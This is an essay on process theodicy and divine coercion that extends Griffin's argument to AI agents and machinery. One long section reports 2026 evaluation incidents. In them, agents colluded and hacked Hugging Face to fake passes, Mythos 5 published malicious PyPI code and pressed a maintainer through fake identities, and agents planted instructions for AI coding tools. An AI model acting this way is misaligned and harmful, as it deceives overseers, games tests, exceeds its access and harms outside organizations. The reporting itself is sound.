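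This answers only part of the objection. A mother can also grab her child before the child reaches the street, and she doesn't need the child to choose anything. Baldwin notices that none of his examples involves holding someone down or moving someone's limbs, but that is the kind of coercion that would have saved lives. Process theologians have to rely on the claim that God can't use it to explain why God doesn't.

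Baldwin was unusually frank about the cost of saying so. If we excuse God for not intervening because God lacks the power, we imply that God ought to intervene if he had it. That suggests in turn that God would be better with more power, which sits badly with the process view that a God who only persuades is greater than one who controls. So he offered four reasons why God would stay out even with the power to step in:

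- People can't act responsibly unless their choices have their normal effects in the world.
- The full harm of a bad choice may take a long time to appear, and interventions would make it harder to learn which choices are bad.
- Science, technology and long-term planning depend on a predictable natural order.
- Occasional interventions would be less fair than the constant influence that God already has on everything.

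To illustrate the problem of fairness, he imagines a farmer who prays for rain for his corn while his neighbor prays for clear weather for his grapes. God can't grant both prayers, but a genocide is not a conflict between two equally reasonable requests. The other reasons also count much more against frequent interventions than against rare ones. If God had given Hitler a fatal heart attack in 1941, people could still have done science and planned for the future. It was already clear by then that Hitler's choices were bad, so people didn't need the next four years to learn it.

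Baldwin may have needed these reasons more than Griffin did. He believed that God has some influence on elementary particles that they can't reject, and he cited the regular light from sources billions of light years away as evidence. If he was right, it is less obvious that God was unable to stop a heart. But his reasons are close to the ones Hasker gives. If they are good, free-will theists can use them too, and process theology loses most of its advantage. Otherwise, process theologians have to admit that they would want God to intervene if God could.

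### Not even once

Philip Clayton, another process theologian, thinks that God could prevent evils but never does. Edwards compares him with Griffin and finds that they largely agree about what happens in the world. Both think that God acts only by persuasion and that miracles never occur. They disagree about why God didn't stop Hitler. Griffin thinks that God couldn't have, because creatures have always had power of their own, which God can't take away. Clayton thinks that all power originally belonged to God, who created the universe from nothing and then gave some of that power away, so God could have stopped Hitler but would not have done so.

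Clayton worked out his reason with Steven Knapp in *The Predicament of Belief* (2011), where they call it the "not-even-once" principle. They argue that if a benevolent God intervened even once to prevent innocent suffering, God would become responsible for intervening whenever doing so would prevent it. Such constant intervention would leave the world too irregular for rational and independent creatures to develop, so God can have such creatures only by never intervening in this way.

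Edwards finds this convincing and adds it to his own theodicy as one of seven considerations he thinks can succeed only together. He gives the example of a plane crash with a hundred people on board and one survivor, who believes God worked a miracle to save him. If the survivor is right, Edwards says, God was horribly unfair to the other ninety-nine. A just God has to save either everyone from every danger or no one. Edwards would not want to live in a world where God saved everyone, because nobody in it would ever need to be brave, careful or kind.

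The fairness argument has a serious flaw. Suppose a rich woman could easily pay for operations for a hundred sick children but pays for only one. She has treated the other ninety-nine badly, but she would not have treated them any better by letting all hundred die. If God has a duty to save people, it comes from their need and God's power to help. Both exist before God saves anyone, so God could not avoid the duty by saving no one.

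Clayton and Knapp could answer that saving no one is the only policy that is both fair and compatible with a regular world. But God could be fair by treating similar cases alike, for instance by stopping every genocide and nothing else. They would presumably call this line arbitrary, because a child who dies of cancer suffers as innocently as one who dies in a gas chamber. This repeats Hick's slippery slope argument, and Griffin's reply about parents applies here too, because if a line has to be drawn somewhere, God can draw it in a sensible place.

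Edwards argues that the laws of nature are statistical and describe how large numbers of things behave on average, so a very rare exception, such as one resurrection among billions of deaths, would hardly affect them. He uses this against both Griffin and Clayton, who treat miracles as a threat to science. It does not refute Griffin's main claim, because a statistical law might permit an event that God still has no way of producing. But it means that Clayton and Knapp can't object to a single intervention on the ground that it would disrupt nature. They have to rely on their claim that one intervention would commit God to countless others.

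Edwards also leaves open whether God might sometimes intervene for another purpose, such as revealing God's nature to someone. This exception could be larger than he suggests. In the New Testament, Paul is on his way to arrest Christians when a vision of Jesus converts him. If God may do that for one persecutor, it is natural to ask why God did not do the same for Hitler.

### Could not and would not

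If God could not have stopped Hitler, God had no duty to stop him, because nobody has a duty to do the impossible. God would still have had a duty to do whatever was possible, such as offering better aims to Hitler and everyone around him, and might still have to answer for bringing about creatures as dangerous as humans. But God's inability to stop Hitler would fully explain why God did nothing more in 1941.

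If God could have stopped Hitler and chose not to, that choice was not necessarily wrong, because God might have had a good enough reason. But someone who defends God has to say what the reason was or give grounds for believing there was one. They can try to justify this omission or a general policy of not intervening. The general policy is easier to defend because they don't have to find a purpose for each murder. But they have to show that it is better than the alternatives, including a policy of intervening only when someone is planning a genocide, and neither Hasker nor Clayton and Knapp have shown this.

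The two excuses also differ in what they imply God would do if able to stop hearts. If Griffin's God gained that ability, Griffin's argument against free-will theism implies that God would have to use it against people like Hitler. Clayton's God already has the ability and would continue not to use it.

Clayton sometimes makes God's restraint sound more like inability. Edwards quotes him as saying that God's decisions about the laws of nature now constrain God, who has to remain consistent with God's own nature. But inability is a weaker excuse when it is chosen. A captain who threw the lifeboats overboard can truthfully say that he can't save his passengers, but he still has to explain why he threw the boats away. So even if Clayton's God can no longer intervene, God still has to justify giving up a power that Griffin's God never had.

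Oord's view is harder to classify, because he believes God is limited by a loving nature that God did not choose. Griffin allowed in his 1981 essay that an essential limit on God's power could come from the powers of other things, from the possibilities open to God, or from something in God's own nature that God's will can't overcome. If Oord is right, his God, like Griffin's, cannot coerce and so has no omissions to justify.

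But a father who carries his daughter away from burning curtains is controlling her out of love. A man too gentle to pull an attacker away from his victim might not deserve much blame, but most people would say he would be more loving if he could do it. Griffin avoids this difficulty because his God would gladly have pulled the attacker away if he were able to.

The God in question is perfectly good and knows everything that anyone could know. Griffin and Hasker agree that even God does not know in advance what people will freely decide, so God could not have known to stop Hitler as a baby. By the summer of 1941, however, God would have known what Hitler intended and what orders he was giving. People often have good reason to suspect that they are mistaken about the facts, selfish or eager for power, and this can justify a strict rule against using force even when they feel sure they are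 right. A perfect being would have no reason for such doubts, so it could not use that justification.

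## Whether parents, police and rebels may coerce

People use force on one another even though they have reason to distrust their own judgment. Parents carry screaming children to bed, police officers handcuff suspects, and rebels shoot soldiers. Most process theologians think some of this force is right, although they believe God never uses it. Basinger (1986), in *Human Coercion*, argued that they can't justify it without giving up something else they believe.

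Basinger's argument concerns coercion in the ordinary sense. He thought the God of process theology could coerce people in this sense, but he granted for the sake of argument that God can't, and asked whether God would if it were possible.

### Would God use force if God could?

Process theologians often write as though parents, police and rebels may not coerce anyone. Ford called divine coercion "incompatible with divine perfection", and Cobb wrote that only persuasion can achieve anything worthwhile. If they are right, a perfect God would not have used force against Hitler even with the power to stop him. Process theologians then can't criticize the God of free-will theism for not using force. They also have trouble explaining why human beings should have fought Hitler, since people who want to be like God would presumably use only persuasion too.

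The same writers imply that the answer is yes when they criticize free-will theism. Griffin thought that a God able to give Hitler a heart attack should have done so, and Ford wrote that a God with the power to bring about good unambiguously would have a duty to use it without delay. On this view, people may use force because God would do the same in their place. But then persuasion is not the best power for every purpose. God lacks a useful ability that any parent has, and can make up for it only by persuading someone else to use force. Basinger thought this would reinforce the common complaint that the God of process theology is weak and struggles with creatures who are in some ways more powerful.

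One of these problems is less serious than Basinger suggests. He says that a God who would coerce but can't is not good in the greatest conceivable sense, because a God who could coerce would be able to do more good. He is right about the amount of good God does, but we don't usually think people are morally better because they have more power to help. A doctor who has run out of antibiotics is no worse a person than one who still has some. So process theologians can still say that God is morally perfect. The objection is more of a problem for the theologian Schubert Ogden, because he claimed that God is as good *for others* as anyone could conceive.

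### The force they allow

Process theologians could escape part of the dilemma by becoming pacifists, but the leading ones refused. Basinger quotes Hartshorne, who wrote in the 1940s that somebody is going to wield brute force, so conscientious people had better keep it as a last resort or the unscrupulous will have a monopoly on it. Ogden thought Christians must side with the oppressed, and that this might require force against those who forcibly destroy other people's freedom. Widick Schroeder, another process thinker, said people must sometimes use force to protect themselves from human and animal predators.

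Cobb went further and defended revolutions. He argued that entrenched interests rarely give way to persuasion and hold on to power through violence that kills many people, so violence against them is sometimes right. His example was Nicaragua, where rebels overthrew the Somoza dictatorship in 1979. In 1982 he wrote that relatively limited violence had ended the massive violence of a corrupt regime, which he called "surely a gain worth the price paid".

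Tens of thousands of people died in that uprising, so the violence was limited only in comparison with what the regime might have gone on to do. By 1982 the new government was fighting US-backed rebels in a war that lasted for most of the decade. This shows how hard it is to know, three years after a revolution, how much harm it will cause, though it doesn't show that Cobb was wrong to support the uprising.

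### Different jobs for God and people

If Cobb was right that Christians should have sided with the rebels, God presumably sided with them too. Basinger considers two ways of saying that God approves of such force but would never use it.

Basinger asks why God might value freedom above justice but want people to value justice above freedom. He points out that Ogden, Cobb and Griffin all describe God as opposed to oppression. His question assumes that agents with the same values should act in the same way, which isn't always true. A judge and a defence lawyer may care equally about justice, but the judge must not argue the defendant's case. Perhaps God's position also calls for special restraint, because human interventions are local and scattered, while God's might make the whole world unpredictable. But Hasker uses a similar reason to defend free-will theism. If process theologians borrow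 it, they can no longer insist that a God able to stop Hitler would have been obliged to stop him.

The other suggestion is that persuasion always works better than force for God, who has constant access to everyone's mind and knows what will move them. Human beings are less persuasive and sometimes need force. Basinger replies that if God's persuasion combined with some human force makes people no freer than God's persuasion alone, God has no reason to approve of human force, and process theologians should be pacifists. If the combination does make people freer, then force is useful, and God would have a reason to use it too.

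That last step may not follow, because it may matter who uses the force. Police usually separate the officer who negotiates with a hostage-taker from the team that may storm the building, because people don't trust someone who is about to shoot them. God might leave force to others for a similar reason, but this excuses God only if others are there to act. If a negotiator were alone with the gunman and could easily take his gun, he would have to do it. No army reached Auschwitz until January 1945, so this reason would not excuse God for failing to stop the killing there before then.

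### What God cannot do and what people should not do

Basinger points out that he can't feed all the starving people in the world, but that this doesn't mean he would disapprove if someone else did. Likewise, even if God cannot coerce, it doesn't follow that people ought not to. Basinger later described process theodicy as based on a metaphysical claim and free-will theodicies as based on a moral one. Because Griffin's claim is metaphysical, a police officer can't use it to decide when to draw a gun.

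Process theologians would need another premise to derive a rule for people from God's inability to coerce. They might say that people should use only the methods God uses, but that would also rule out bandaging a wound, which God can't do either. Or they might say that God can't coerce because coercion is incompatible with love. This is close to Oord's view, and it would give God's inability some moral weight. But Oord also thinks that people may deserve blame for not using their bodies to prevent harm, so he can't believe that loving people never use force.

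"God cannot coerce" also doesn't imply that God would coerce if able. A man who can't swim has an excuse for not rescuing a drowning child, but we can't infer from that whether he would have gone in if he could swim. Process theologians have to decide whether God would coerce if able from what they believe about God's character.

### Griffin's answer

Griffin's argument about Hitler suggests that he thought God would use force if able. He also allows people to use force, and writes in his essay on imitating God that coercion "will still have to be used in some situations". He first wrote the essay for a 1980 conference on the Holocaust, before Basinger's article appeared.

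Griffin might object, as he did to Hasker, that he was only arguing within his opponents' framework, and that complete control is impossible in his own.

This reply is much less convincing for ordinary coercion, which is clearly possible because parents do it every day. If God wants a bystander to pull away a man who is beating a child and won't stop, then God thinks that force is sometimes better than persuasion alone, even if God could never use it.

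Griffin then has to qualify the claim he made with Cobb in 1976 that persuasive power is the greatest of all powers. He can still defend a narrower version. A father can carry his daughter out of a room, but he can't force her to enjoy music or forgive her brother. Force can stop a murder, but it can't produce anything that depends on people's own response. If Griffin is right that God drew atoms, cells and people out of chaos by persuasion, that is a good reason to call persuasion the more creative power, though its creativity is little help to someone who needs rescuing within seconds.

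### Imitating a God who only persuades

Griffin thought that what people believe about God's power affects how they use their own. He argued that people have a religious drive to be in harmony with whatever they feel to be holy, and that this mostly means imitating it. People who feel that God controls things by force will therefore feel godlike when they use force. People who feel that God persuades will try to persuade others whenever possible. They will still use force sometimes, but will regret that persuasion failed.

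Griffin illustrates this with Romans 12:19, in which Paul tells Christians never to avenge themselves because vengeance belongs to God. He thinks people who read the verse in the usual way learn that they shouldn't take revenge, but also that God does, which makes them want to join in. He prefers a passage in Luke that tells people to love their enemies because God is kind to the ungrateful and the selfish.

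In the lecture *Postmodern Theology for the Church*, Griffin (1993) adds that Calvinists used the biblical picture of God leading the Israelites into battle in Canaan to justify taking America from the people who lived there. He thinks atheists also imitate what they believe created the world, so if they believe ruthless competition created it, they will tend to behave ruthlessly.

Some history counts against this theory. Most Mennonites believed in an all-powerful God who would punish the wicked, but for centuries they refused to fight, partly because they thought vengeance belonged to God. The theory is also hard to test, because it explains the violence of believers and atheists alike by imitation. Griffin has a stronger case if he claims only that people find it easier to be cruel when they think God is cruel.

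Griffin's criticism of Romans also applies to his own position. If God never uses force but sometimes wants a police officer to use it, the officer is told to do as God says, not as God does. According to Griffin, the desire to imitate God goes deeper than the desire to obey. So the officer may keep trying to persuade a gunman who is already shooting. Griffin would probably welcome some reluctance to use force, but here it could get people killed.

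Griffin could answer that people should imitate God's purpose and not God's method. An apprentice who admires a one-armed carpenter tries to care about the work as much as he does, but she still uses both hands. Griffin's God does everything possible for every creature, and people can use their arms to do things that God can't. But this answer works only if love is what people most want to imitate in God, and Griffin's essay often suggests that it is persuasion.

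### Saving people through people

Griffin wrote in 1981 that God's way is to save us "through our activities, not in spite of them". He worried that people might destroy all life on Earth, and thought belief in a God who could prevent this made good people complacent. In the essay on imitation, he asks whether the battle against evil can matter if God could have won it centuries ago and didn't. Belief in such a God may make some people complacent, as swimmers may take more risks when a lifeguard is watching, but people who believed in miracles also founded many hospitals.

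Oord later developed the same idea in his remark about people acting as God's hands and feet. Suppose a woman walks past a fight, God gives her the sense that she ought to help, and she pushes the attacker away. Only the push is coercive, but if God wanted her to push him, God shares responsibility for it, just as a man who persuades his friend to use force shares responsibility for what the friend does. Process theologians can therefore say that God never coerces anyone, but not that God bears no responsibility for coercion.

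The woman also can't be sure that the idea came from God. Griffin holds that God never determines any event alone, and concludes that there can be no infallible revelation. He is talking about scripture, but the point applies equally to a rebel who feels called to plant a bomb. The feeling may come from God, from anger or from both. Georg Elser may have been right to try to kill Hitler, but his bomb killed a waitress, among others. If Griffin is right, nobody who uses force can be certain that God approves.

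### Conditions for using force

In the passages that Basinger quotes and in Griffin's essay, process thinkers mention several conditions for using force:

- People should try persuasion whenever possible and keep force as a last resort (Hartshorne and Griffin).
- They may use it against those who forcibly destroy other people's freedom (Ogden).
- The violence should be limited, and the result should be worth the cost (Cobb).
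- The people who use it should be conscientious and intelligent (Hartshorne).
- They should regret having to use it (Griffin).

A father who grabs his daughter as she runs into the road has not tried persuasion first, and nobody thinks he should have. So "whenever possible" must mean whenever there is time for persuasion to work. His daughter isn't destroying anyone's freedom, either. He uses force for her own good, and none of these conditions explains when that is acceptable. Most people would let him restrain a confused grandfather for the same reason, but not a healthy neighbor who wants to go climbing in bad weather.

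Police officers arrest embezzlers as well as murderers. Cobb's remark that no society can exist without some coercion might cover this, but it sets no limit on how much is acceptable. A conscientious and intelligent officer can also arrest the wrong person, which is why many countries require warrants, give suspects a lawyer and leave the verdict to a court. Hartshorne's condition is a poor substitute for these rules, because almost everyone who uses force believes they are conscientious. Regret isn't much of a safeguard either, since an officer can sincerely regret hitting a man who had already surrendered.

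Rebels usually have no fair court to appeal to, so they have to judge their own case. Cobb says a follower of Whitehead can't reject violence absolutely, but he also says inequality may be justified, and so may using violence to defend it. A government and the rebels fighting it could therefore both quote him. Cobb would tell them to compare the harm from fighting with the harm from leaving things as they are. But that comparison doesn't settle how likely the rebels must be to win, how many bystanders they may put at risk, or who will make them give up their weapons afterwards.

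### A world government and its police

Griffin's most ambitious political proposal, global governance, raises the same questions on a much larger scale. In the 1993 lecture, he blames the growth of destructive power on anarchy, meaning the lack of any authority above separate states. He borrows the writer Andrew Schmookler's "parable of the tribes", in which one tribe becomes aggressive and its peaceful neighbors have to fight back, submit or flee, so power spreads whether they want it to or not. Under global governance, states would settle their disputes by democratic deliberation about the good of the whole instead of by brute power. Griffin says the topic is enormous and he can only allude to it, and he does not discuss who would enforce the decisions.

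Schmookler's parable suggests that someone would have to use coercion. If every state but one disarmed and agreed to deliberate, the armed state would be in the position of the aggressive tribe. A world government would need police or soldiers to stop it, or at least the authority to call on other states' soldiers. But if that government became oppressive, its victims would have no other country to escape to and no foreign army to help them.

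The limits on power that Griffin does discuss are mainly moral and religious. He thinks people can challenge a state in the name of justice only if they believe justice is real. He also thinks belief in life after death gives them courage, because the state then no longer controls everything that matters to them. He wants Christians to pray even for those who do the most harm, and to see them as good creatures whom God loves. These beliefs might make officials more humane and dissidents braver. But officials who held them all could still imprison the wrong people, so a world government would also need courts that could release the prisoners and elections that could remove the officials.

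## Software agents that broke into real systems in 2026

Griffin claimed that moving things by force takes a body. Parents, police officers and rebels use their bodies when they coerce people, but in July 2026, AI agents with no limbs broke into computers belonging to several companies. An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task over many steps, for example by running commands or sending messages. Griffin died in 2022 and did not discuss such agents, but they are a good test of his claim.

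Three cases are well documented, and all began as tests. AI companies and government institutes measure how well models can break into computers, and usually switch off some of the safeguards that customers' versions have. In each case, agents moved from practice targets to real ones.

### Servers with no say

In early July, OpenAI ran a test in which agents had to find and use flaws in software. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were mainly looking for clues about how the test was scored, so they could fake a pass.

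According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own code on 41 of the server units that process Hugging Face's datasets, gained full control of at least one machine and copied four private collections of code. They also altered some private code, but the change never reached the live service. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents they were. The company had found no sign of tampering with public models and datasets. It rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

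Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. On 27 June, its staff traced suspicious activity to one of these tests, but the response team advised that there was no need to stop it.

In Griffin's terms, a server is an aggregate and cannot decide what it does. When the agents' code ran, the server responded as a billiard ball does when struck by a cue. A server lets in anyone with the right credentials unless someone has programmed it to check for something else, whereas a human guard can become suspicious of a visitor with a valid pass and keep them out. Everyday talk of servers "accepting" passwords and "refusing" requests obscures this difference. Hugging Face's systems did block some of the agents' attempts, but they did so as a locked door would, without deciding to.

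The contribution Griffin has in mind is self-determination, which the servers lack, even though their own programs determined what happened when the agents' code arrived. A billiard ball lacks it too, and Griffin says that the cue coerces the ball, although the ball's weight and shape affect how it rolls.

The agents are harder to classify. Griffin would presumably have called a computer running an AI model an aggregate, like a car. If he was right, the break-in was one aggregate acting on another, with no mind directing it as a billiard player's mind directs the hand. If AI agents have experiences, they may be individuals that use machines as bodies. Under either view, the server could not choose how to respond.

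Whether the agents can determine themselves affects how we describe what they did to one another. Wijk and colleagues found "recruiter" agents that pressed other agents to run experiments likely to ruin those other agents' chances of passing. This would be persuasion between people, but it can't be persuasion between aggregates, however similar the messages look, because Griffin's persuasion requires something that can determine itself. Nobody can tell from the messages alone whether an agent can do that.

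### A package that ran on 15 systems

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which the company's Claude models broke into the systems of three organizations. The models were told that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a contractor.

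In four of the runs, a made-up company in the exercise shared its name with a real company's website. Claude broke into the real company's systems and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In another run, a model scanned about 9,000 targets and got into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

In the remaining run, a model called Mythos 5 published a package with harmful code hidden in it on PyPI, the public library of Python software. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One was a security company's scanner, which routinely installs packages to check them for harmful code. Mythos 5 obtained the company's credentials through the package and used them to get further into its systems.

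Like Hugging Face's servers, the scanner had no control over what happened to it. Mythos 5 had not targeted the scanner and had no information about the security company when it published the package. In Griffin's terms this was still coercion, just as a falling rock coerces whatever car it lands on.

Two of the three organizations had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third. The agents bypassed people and dealt only with their machines, whereas the girl whose father carries her out of a room knows what is happening and can object.

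In July, Anthropic considered these incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values. In September it took a more severe view of the PyPI case, writing that the model's behavior there worried it most and that there had been clear evidence that the internet was real. Early in that run, Mythos 5 had written in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution", but it then concluded that it was in a simulation and went ahead. When Anthropic's researchers edited the record of the run to make it more obvious that the internet was real, the model still attacked.

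### A maintainer who refused

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found agents that tried to influence people as well as machines. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise. In ten of them, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they didn't have to break out to get it.

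In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 proposed a change containing harmful code to a real open-source project. The change needed the maintainer's approval. The agent created several false identities and used them to press the maintainer to accept it.

SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that a student, Sinan Can Demir, warned the maintainer that the code was harmful. Two of the agent's accounts argued with him, and he began to doubt his conclusion. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help examine it, and confirmed that it was harmful. The maintainer rejected the change.

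The agent's attempt was persuasion in Griffin's sense, because the maintainer could refuse and did. AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real-world harm, but it warned that several attempts had nearly succeeded and that human vigilance had stopped them.

The agent also emailed people harmful files. This mixes persuasion with coercion, much as billiards does on Griffin's account. A misleading email persuades someone to open a file, and the file then makes the computer run harmful code. The agent also tried to avoid having to persuade a person, by planting hidden instructions for AI coding tools to find and follow. If that had worked, a programmer's own tools might have run the code without the programmer deciding anything.

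Demir and the false accounts all tried to persuade the maintainer in the same online discussion, and Griffin's definition puts them in the same category. But Demir gave a true warning, while the accounts lied about who they were and what the code was for. Deceived people still make up their own minds, so they keep all the self-determination that Griffin's definition requires. Deception wrongs them by giving them false information to decide on, and it can wrong them even when it fails, as a con man wrongs a customer who sees through him.

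Griffin could accept all this, since he granted in his reply to Hasker that it would be morally questionable for God to deceive people. But it means we can't conclude that an agent treats people well just because it only persuades them.

AISI could not say at first when the agent had understood that it was dealing with real people. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports two analyses published on 23 October. AISI found that Mythos 5 continued the attack even when researchers repeatedly told it that its target was a real person unrelated to the test. It often acknowledged that it might cause harm but continued. Anthropic restarted the run many times from one point in the record, and Mythos 5 launched the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. The 83% figure doesn't measure how often Mythos 5 would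 do this in other situations, but it makes the attack hard to dismiss as a fluke.

### Reading, copying and locking out

In none of these cases did an agent deliberately lock people out of their systems or data. Criminals do this with ransomware, which scrambles an organization's files until the organization pays. Ransomware coerces only the computers in Griffin's sense, because the staff can still decide to pay, refuse or restore backups, but it also coerces the staff in the ordinary sense. Doctors who can't open their patients' records are in much the same position as the carried child.

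The closest case to a lockout happened inside OpenAI on 4 July, when heavy activity by agents made an internal service unavailable. The next day, OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator control of the service, and the company took it offline. The agents had stopped OpenAI's staff from using the service, but apparently as a side effect, so "coercion" may be too strong a word. In another case that Kumari mentions, Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 altered a real website's database during a test in July. If a change like that kept the owners from using their data, it would restrict them much as a lockout would.

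Much of what the agents did to outside organizations was reading and copying private material, which coerces nobody in the ordinary sense. A burglar who photographs a sleeping woman's diary wrongs her, even though she can still do everything she could do before. Asking only whom an AI system has forced to do something would therefore miss many of the people it has wronged.

### Network access as a body

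A network connection lets a software agent act on other things, as Griffin thought a body does for a person. The agent runs on chips, and its output travels through cables as electrical signals or light until it changes the state of another machine. So the idea of a body in Griffin's argument has to be broader than arms and legs. Any physical channel to a thing counts if its signals can change what the thing does.

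Unlike a body, a network usually belongs to someone else, and an agent can lose its connection to it without being damaged. The network may be more like the billiard player's cue, with the chips as the hand. Griffin's argument applies either way, because he thinks the ball is coerced whether a hand or a cue strikes it.

The incidents are consistent with the idea that a network connection serves a software agent as a body. The attack on Hugging Face stopped when the company cut off the agents' access on 13 July. AISI shut down its runs and isolated the machines within an hour of its security alert. Claude had been told that it had no internet access, but it still reached three organizations because the connection was there.

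These break-ins partly support Griffin, since the agents moved other machines only through physical channels. But they also show that an agent needs very little force when the target machine supplies the power, because a faint signal can start a large computer on hours of work. A God who could shift a few electrons at the right moment could do a great deal in a world full of computers, so Griffin again has to say that electrons respond to God too slowly.

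An AI system can persuade or coerce through the same connection, depending on whether a person or a machine is at the other end. When Mythos 5 offered harmful code to the open-source project, a person had to approve it and refused. When it put harmful code on PyPI, the security company's scanner installed it automatically. PyPI's own automatic checks later removed the package, so automation can also stop an attack. But whenever an organization automates an approval that a person used to give, a message can take effect without persuading anyone.

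## Whether an AI that controls machinery can plead inability

A message from an AI system can start a program on a distant server. The same kind of message can run a motor or open a valve. Engineers call such devices actuators because they turn a signal into physical movement, and AI systems already control many of them.

### Robot arms, laboratories and cooling plants

In March 2025 Google DeepMind introduced Gemini Robotics, a model that takes in camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and works out how a robot's arms should move. Robots running the model folded paper and packed lunch boxes. After extra training on a set of long, fiddly tasks, it succeeded at them about four times in five. A person tells the robot what to do but does not approve each movement. In an earlier project, DeepMind kept every working robot within sight of a supervisor with an off switch, and the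 robots stopped automatically if the force on their joints grew too large.

In early 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that they had connected the model GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. The model designed experiments on making proteins outside living cells, machines mixed and measured the samples, and the model used the results to plan the next round. After tens of thousands of reactions, the model had cut the cost of making a test protein by about 40%. Software checked that the machines could carry out each design, and people still handled the chemical supplies.

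Google has let AI run the cooling in some of its data centres since 2018. Every few minutes the system reads thousands of sensors and chooses new settings for the cooling equipment. A separate control system checks these settings against limits set by the operators, who can take over at any time.

Cars provide a more direct comparison with God. In his 1981 essay, Griffin says there is no way God can stop a car with a sleeping driver from crashing into oncoming cars. Many new cars now brake automatically when a camera or radar detects an obstacle and the driver doesn't react, and some also steer themselves back into their lane. Although these systems fail fairly often at high speed and sometimes brake when nothing is in the way, they can control the car directly, without having to persuade anything or wake the driver.

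### What Griffin said about computers

Griffin's argument about bodies implies that an AI that runs machinery can coerce, even though God cannot. Motors, valves and presses are aggregates, so other aggregates can coerce them. The AI runs on chips in a particular place, and cables connect those chips to the machines. It therefore has a local body between itself and the rest of the world, which Griffin says people have and God lacks. It can also use the machines to coerce people's bodies, just as the father coerces his daughter's body when he carries her out of the room. Griffin was writing about God, so this application to AI is an inference from his premises.

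The AI may itself be an aggregate, which complicates the comparison with people. Griffin's 1981 list of aggregates includes typewriters and cars but not computers. Griffin (1998) discusses computers in one paragraph of *Unsnarling the World-Knot*, a book about the relation between mind and body. He thinks silicon atoms may have some slight experience, so he does not rule out conscious machines on the ground that silicon is dead matter. He objects that nothing can jump straight from simple atoms to a mind like ours. Evolution took about four billion years to produce such minds, and each level of experience depended on the one below: minds on cells, and cells on the smaller structures inside them.

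A conscious machine would therefore need something like a brain, made of billions of units whose experience was about as rich as a brain cell's. The units would not have to contain carbon. But Griffin thinks such a machine would be so unlike any computer "actual or even remotely possible today" that it would need another name. He concludes that computers can't have freedom, consciousness or any unified experience.

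Computer chips fit Griffin's description of aggregates well. In a rock, the molecules' slight deviations cancel out, and engineers similarly design chips so that the behavior of a single electron makes no difference. A digital circuit treats any voltage in one range as a 1 and any voltage in another range as a 0.

However, Griffin also says we have to settle by observation which things are more than aggregates. The test is whether a thing's behavior seems to require a central agent with some power to determine itself. Few people in 1998 would have said that a computer's behavior did. The answer is less obvious for an AI agent that works towards a goal for hours, changes its plan when something fails, and writes down reasons for and against what it is about to do. Griffin could reply that this behavior does not *require* a central agent, since the program, data and hardware together account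 for every step. But many neuroscientists would say something similar about people and their brains, and Griffin does not accept it there.

An AI that controls machinery can coerce things whether it is an individual or an aggregate. If it is an individual, it is in roughly the position of a person, with machines for limbs. If it is an aggregate, it can coerce things even more directly than a person can. A billiard player has to persuade a hand to move, but a mindless computer connected to a press has nothing to persuade. Such a computer is all body, and so the reverse of Griffin's God, who has no body with which to coerce things.

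The difference does matter for blame. An aggregate makes no decisions, so it makes no sense to blame or excuse it. If a smoke alarm fails to sound during a fire, the alarm has done nothing wrong, though the manufacturer or the landlord may have. If AI systems are aggregates, asking whether one had an excuse for not acting means asking whether the people who built and installed it had one.

Matthew Segall, a process philosopher who writes about AI, comes close to this view with a different argument. In Footnotes2Plato's *Human Consciousness and Machine Intelligence* (2025), he says the question of whether machines can become conscious is very confused. He would rather ask what kind of beings people become as they grow more entangled with machines. He thinks human minds have always extended into their tools, starting with fire and stone axes. If that is true of AI, a system that runs a factory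 extends the agency of the engineers and managers who put it there, and its failures to act are partly their failures.

### Many bodies are not the same as none

An AI model that controls a robot arm in each of 500 factories has 500 bodies to push things with, whereas Griffin's God has none. Like Griffin's God, the model has no single location, since it can run in several data centres at once, but that doesn't stop it from using the arm in Osaka to lift a box there.

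Griffin complained that traditional theologians thought of God as "a ubiquitous Superman", who is everywhere and can also move things by force. He thought this was confused, because only something in a particular place can push. A widely installed AI system would be closer to that picture than anything Griffin believed in, although it would still act only from particular places and be absent from most of the world.

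Whether an AI system can help therefore depends on the time and place. A system that controls robots in Osaka can't catch a worker who falls off a ladder in Ohio. Even in Osaka, it needs a sensor that detects the fall, a machine strong enough to help, and enough time. Engineers can check all of these conditions and often change them. Griffin's God never has a localized body, and nobody decided this.

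### The press

Suppose an AI system runs a factory that stamps metal parts. A worker reaches into a press to free a jammed part just as the ram, the heavy upper half of the press, is about to come down. A camera above the press shows the worker's arm, and the system can send a signal that stops the ram.

Whether it can send the signal in time is partly a matter of arithmetic. American safety rules for mechanical presses deal with a similar problem, which is how far from the press to put a light beam that stops the ram when a hand breaks it. They assume that a hand moves at 63 inches per second, or about 1.6 metres per second, so that

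minimum distance = 1.6 metres per second × stopping time.

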